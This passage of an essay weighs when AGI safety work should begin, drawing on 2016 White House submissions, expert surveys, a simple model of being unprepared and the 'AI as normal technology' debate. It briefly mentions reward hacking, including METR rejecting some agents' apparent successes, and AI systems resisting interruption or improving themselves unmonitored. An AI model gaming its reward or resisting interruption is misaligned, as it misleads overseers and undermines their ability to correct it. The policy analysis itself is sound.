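The essay gives a good reason for this. People are unsure how hard each task is for a machine, so the first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty they most overestimated. Deep Blue's win at chess is an example. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was better evidence of progress because its methods were more general. The proofs of 2026 can be interpreted either way. General-purpose models found many of them, which suggests broad progress, but the task may have been easier for machines than people expected because a program can check every step of a proof.

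He was less accurate in predicting that the field's state of mind would hardly change. The date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments met at Bletchley Park that November. Concern about AGI became respectable without any agreement on when AGI would arrive, much as one would expect from Grace's account.

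But an alarm that makes one response respectable may not make a stronger one respectable. Grace observes that people who agree it is reasonable to go and look for a fire may still laugh at someone who jumps out of the window. Holding a summit is now uncontroversial, but halting the development of larger models is not. Yudkowsky could fairly say that people have started to discuss the danger but hardly anyone has taken strong action in response.

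### Building an alarm

People decided how much smoke should set off a fire alarm, and others made rules about what people must do when it rings. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, persuading respected authorities that they matter, agreeing on precautions, and publishing how close the latest systems are to reaching the benchmarks.

The main advantage of tying a precaution to an AI capability is that people can agree on it without agreeing on a date. Erdil and Hassabis could both accept that a company should bring in outside inspectors once AI can do most of the company's research, although their forecasts for when that will happen are many years apart. People also find it easier to write a cautious rule years ahead than to be the first in a group to show alarm.

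Nobody had attached an action to the White House milestones of 2016, so they were not an alarm in this sense. Some companies' own rules come closer to being one. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to specified dangerous abilities, and followed it when adding safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. The company wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so its decision lacked the outside authority that Grace recommends. The rule also concerned a particular danger rather than whether AGI was near.

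Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would propose a convincing alarm for AGI, and expected that the next person to try would propose something completely different. Uncertain measurements are another obstacle. If governments had agreed to act when AI's 50% time horizon reached 24 hours, officials could not have told from METR's range of 5 to 61 hours for early 2026 whether AI had reached that threshold. They would have had to decide beforehand whether the low, central or high estimate should trigger the alarm.

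## Whether safety work should wait for an expert verdict

In a *Wired* interview in autumn 2016, President Barack Obama said it was prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He added that if it was three or five decades away, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reported the remark in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

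Obama's plan leaves much of the safety work until AGI is visibly approaching. Whether that is safe depends on both how long the work takes and when AGI arrives, but expert panels usually give an opinion only on when AGI will arrive.

### When one policy suits both cases

The National Science and Technology Council argued that near-term policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligent AI were justified. If that is true, policymakers can set near-term policy without knowing how likely the danger is. For example, a hospital should protect its AI software from hackers whether or not superintelligence is coming.

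The claim fails for any measure that is useful only if the fears are justified. A treaty limiting the largest training runs would be expensive and would do little about biased loan decisions, so its value depends almost entirely on the chance of a dangerous superintelligence. If such a treaty takes 20 years to negotiate and enforce, work on it also has to begin in the near term, the period the council was discussing.

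Sometimes the two cases call for opposite measures. When a company publishes a model's parameters, outside researchers can study it and build defences with it, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described this as a dilemma for policymakers. They doubt that superintelligence is a realistic threat, but they do not think the same policies suit everyone.

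Even a shared list of policies doesn't settle how much to spend on each. The council recommended investing in research on long-term risks, and a government following that advice could spend $10 million or $1 billion a year, depending on how seriously it took those risks.

### What people told the White House in 2016

In MIRI's response to the White House's request for comments, Nate Soares argued that it was prudent to start work on making advanced AI safe, because researchers did not know when breakthroughs would come and could already tackle several open problems. He also feared that designers racing to finish first would cut corners. Yet MIRI recommended against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain and AI could save many lives.

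Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four topics that researchers could begin at once:

- overseeing a system when people can rarely check its work
- keeping a system from resisting interruption
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward by an unintended shortcut
- learning what people value without asking them directly

Other respondents thought the danger was remote or imaginary. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, warned against "alarmist narratives". Thierer and Castillo (2016) asked for patience and "permissionless innovation", which lets people experiment with new technologies by default. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but he also called AI safety research urgent and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

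People who disagreed about superintelligence therefore agreed on a good deal of policy, and the council's claim fairly described the debate in 2016. MIRI called the council's recommendations on AGI "reasonable". The agreement did not last. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. People who believe this want to stop companies from building one, which others have no reason to do.

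The 2016 proposals also show how much early work can achieve. Reward hacking is now a practical problem, as METR found when its reviewers rejected some of the agents' apparent successes. Developers routinely train models on people's preferences, a simple form of value learning. MIRI's list also included decision theory and how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet proved, but these have had much less effect on today's models.

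In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the council's report itself. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, but Hibbard thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He blamed the council's underestimate of AI for its weak recommendations on transparency, which covered state and local systems that received federal money. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

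Hibbard's example is a good test of the phrase "almost exactly the same". Both sides wanted transparency, but a rule for a city's benefits software is far narrower than a rule for every leading laboratory. Hibbard offered little evidence about when machines would match people, but his argument hardly needed any, because companies would need years to adapt to such a rule even if AGI were decades away.

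### Etzioni's 25 years

The best-known argument for waiting came from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In 2016 he asked fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied, 41% of those he asked.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
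| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years", but he did consider it a threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from answers about a date. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by that logic, people should also ignore any climate catastrophe more than 25 years away.

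They also cited an earlier survey by Bostrom, in which more than half of the respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. But only 29 people on that list replied, so "more than half" may have been as few as 15.

Another weakness of Etzioni's question was that it allowed only one answer. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would have had to choose "more than 25 years", as would someone who gave it a 1% chance. Their answers look the same in the survey results, although the first person has a strong reason to prepare soon.

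In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but did not accept that his own inference was wrong. "Time will tell", he wrote. We can find out whether superintelligence arrives before 2041 by waiting. But if it does not, that will not show that safety work was unwarranted, just as an asteroid can be worth tracking even if it misses the Earth.

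### Asteroids, aliens and treaties

Russell made the argument more general in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He wrote that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on when it will occur and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

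Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, while nobody is making a similar investment in moving billions of people to Mars. He said a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined an advanced alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, humanity automatically replies that it is out of the office and will answer when it returns.

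The reply in the joke is absurd, but the comparison with AGI is imperfect. The aliens are certain to come and people can't postpone them, whereas AGI may not arrive this century and people can decide not to build it. Delay is reckless because nobody knows how long preparation would take, which is also the reason Russell gives in the asteroid case. If everyone knew that preparing for the aliens took 13 years, humanity could safely leave the message unanswered for 17.

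Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take "many years, if not decades", while the date of AGI is unknown. A treaty would also need a way to catch cheating. That is difficult because software is easy to hide, so governments might have to rely on special features built into advanced chips. Bengio admitted that before ChatGPT he had not expected AI with its abilities for decades, and he took this mistake as a reason to plan for a wide range of dates.

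People who expect AGI later have made the same case. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still called for work to begin, on the grounds that a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination.

Together, these replies rest on the premises that a forecast with a late median can still include a sizeable chance of early arrival and that preparation takes a long time. Neither premise requires believing that AGI is near.

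### The chance of being unprepared

Let F(t) be the probability that AGI arrives within t years, and A the probability that it arrives at all this century. Preparation takes P years, and L is the number of years between a recognised sign that AGI is near and its arrival. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that unfinished preparation has no value.

People who start now will be unprepared if AGI arrives in less than P years:

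chance of being unprepared = F(P)

People who wait for a sign will have only L years. If L is at least P, they do as well as those who start now, because they fail only when AGI comes too soon for anyone. If L is shorter than P, they are never ready in time:

chance of being unprepared = F(P) if L ≥ P, or A if L < P

We can apply this to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose experts' median answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. One precedent for P is the ozone treaty, which took 13 years.

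| Preparation time | Start now | Wait, with 5 years' warning | Wait, with 15 years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 13 years | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 24 years | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 39 years | 60% | 80% | 80% |

(The 5% in the top row assumes that the probability builds up evenly until 2039.)

If preparation takes 13 years and the warning sign comes five years before AGI, waiting for the sign raises the chance of being unprepared from 20% to 80%, even though AGI is forecast to be more likely after 2050 than before. If the sign comes 15 years ahead, waiting adds no risk. How warning time compares with preparation time therefore matters more than the median forecast date.

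Nobody knows L in advance, for the reasons Yudkowsky and his critics debated. If q is the probability that the warning will be long enough, waiting gives

chance of being unprepared = F(P) + (1 − q) × [A − F(P)]

If preparation takes 13 years, this is 50% when q is 50%, and 26% when q is 90%. Uncertainty about P, the preparation time, has a similar effect. Suppose people expect 15 years of warning, but preparation is equally likely to take 13 years or 24. The chance of being unprepared is then 50% if they wait and 30% if they start now.

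A government might instead wait for a better assessment and start on a fixed date. If it began the 13-year programme in 2037, it would finish in 2050, and the chance of finishing too late would be 40% instead of 20%. Each year of delay adds a little under two percentage points to that chance.

### What would reverse the conclusion

The most obvious way to make waiting safe is to leave less work for after the verdict. If governments had already drafted the laws, trained the inspectors and agreed on the tests, the remaining work might fit into a few years of warning. Since all of that would have to be done before the verdict, this is an argument for starting with the slowest parts.

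Starting now can also be pointless if preparation would take too long. If preparation takes a century, no one can be ready for AGI that arrives this century. The same is true if preparation takes 13 years and AGI is certain to arrive within five. In this simple model, someone who expects AGI in 2028 has less reason to begin a 13-year programme than someone who expects it in 2050. The person who expects it in 2028 should instead look for measures that take two years, or for a way to delay AGI.

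Early work may also suit the wrong kind of machine. A safety researcher in 1990 might have concentrated on expert systems, and little of that work would apply to a neural network. With five years of warning and 13 years of preparation, an early start lowers the chance of being unprepared by 60 percentage points multiplied by the chance that work begun now will fit the AGI that eventually arrives. If the chance of a fit is one half, the reduction is 30 points. If it is one in twenty, the reduction is only three points, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

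Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm that preparation could do. A bad law could entrench a few companies or keep useful tools from the people who defend hospitals against hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection and another that changes the calculation more.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have effects as large as those of electricity, but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they argue that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Companies must first turn a model into a product, then users must learn to work with it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model does not remove the delays. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks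 are obvious.

Their evidence comes mostly from high-stakes uses. They compiled about 50 applications in which institutions make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as assessing criminal risk. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that is still learning can kill people, which forces developers to expand trials slowly.

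If they are right, the relevant warning is much longer than L. Suppose serious harm comes 20 years after AGI because institutions take that long to depend on it. A government would then not need to forecast AGI, because it could begin a 13-year programme once AGI existed and still finish seven years before the harm.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Even AI that improved itself would not change their conclusion, since the main obstacles are outside the AI itself.

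They also distrust the probabilities in calculations like the one above. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on such numbers. They propose *resilience* instead, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell noted that their argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

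### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Hospitals had been slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In another study, 79% of legal professionals used AI, up from 19% a year earlier.

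These figures show that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but not that AI has taken over much of the work. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan, for example, still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The group has a stronger point about AI companies, which don't need a hospital's approval to use a new model in their own research and are already skilled at using it. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research inside a laboratory, the 20-year delay may shrink to nearly zero, and the comparison between P and L applies again.

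The group replied that probability estimates for nuclear war are also rough. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%, yet governments still prepare for one. The group also noted that in early March 2020 some people considered a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to act on. It admitted that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, had come to nothing. One well-chosen case therefore can't show how often speculative fears are right, but extreme uncertainty is still not a reason to assume safety.

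The AI Futures Project then granted its opponents' timeline for the sake of argument. It argued that if the crisis is 25, 50 or even 200 years away, people should still take basic steps now, as earlier generations should have done about climate change and antibiotic resistance. The group acknowledges that this argument is weaker the further away the crisis is, because risks become harder to foresee.

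Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, saying the reply mostly did not address their argument. But in November 2025 the two camps jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. According to its abstract, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that the problem of aligning AI remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that developers should face transparency rules and independent audits. They also wanted governments to be able to track AI development and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored.

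So people who disagree about almost everything to do with AGI's arrival still support the same list of policies, much as the National Science and Technology Council predicted. Their list is longer than the council's and includes a precaution against runaway self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, reaches some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions from the opposite premise. It argues that because AI is abnormal, it is especially important not to slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

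### Delay or resilience

The camps disagree about whether governments should slow AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan centres on a verified deal between the United States and China, followed by about a decade of work on alignment.

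In the calculation, this plan delays the arrival of superintelligence instead of shortening the preparation. A 13-year programme begun in 2026 would finish in 2039, a year before superintelligence arrived. The benefit depends on the deal holding. If it lasted only six months, it would lower the chance of being unprepared by less than one percentage point, based on the experts' forecast.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions of this kind to fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they point out that nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, while the basic techniques of AI are widely known. They think openly available models are only months behind the best. To enforce the restrictions, a government would need to license models and perhaps limit what researchers could publish. A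 single discovery that made training cheaper could still make the restrictions ineffective, leaving a society that had relied on them badly prepared.

They would put the effort into defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, for example, and security experts could use AI to find weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids.

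Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in the essay that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, so the long delay they expect applies to jobs and the economy but not to misuse. They also call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". Resilience also takes time to build, and a government that has not begun gets no protection from it.

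### The cost of false alarms

The one advantage of waiting is that people avoid the burden of preparing for something that doesn't happen. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

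False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI distracting, harmful and now effectively proven wrong.

*MIT Technology Review* asked safety researchers about this in "The AI doomers feel undeterred" (December 2025). Russell replied that the case for safety work had never depended on AGI being imminent, and repeated the asteroid comparison. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more worried that people who had forecast very early dates could lose credibility once those dates passed.

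The officials' inference was weak, because one product can't refute a forecast for 2030 or 2050, and models improved greatly over the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had the most to gain from the new mood, thought it strange that a single release had changed so many minds.

Toner's concern is harder to dismiss, because even a well-calibrated warning usually looks like a false alarm. If the experts' forecast is right, someone who warns of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 has an 80% chance of seeming wrong. Giving the probability along with the date helps, because a missed date is then much weaker evidence against the forecast. Someone who tries to get a minister's attention by saying that AGI will arrive in 2027 will find it harder to get a hearing in 2028 if it hasn't.

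The evidence needed also depends on the measure. Independent audits and rules for reporting AI accidents would be useful even if AGI never came, so adopting them because of a false alarm would waste little. A ban on publishing model parameters would deprive researchers and small companies of useful tools while it was in force, so its supporters need much better evidence that the danger is real and close.
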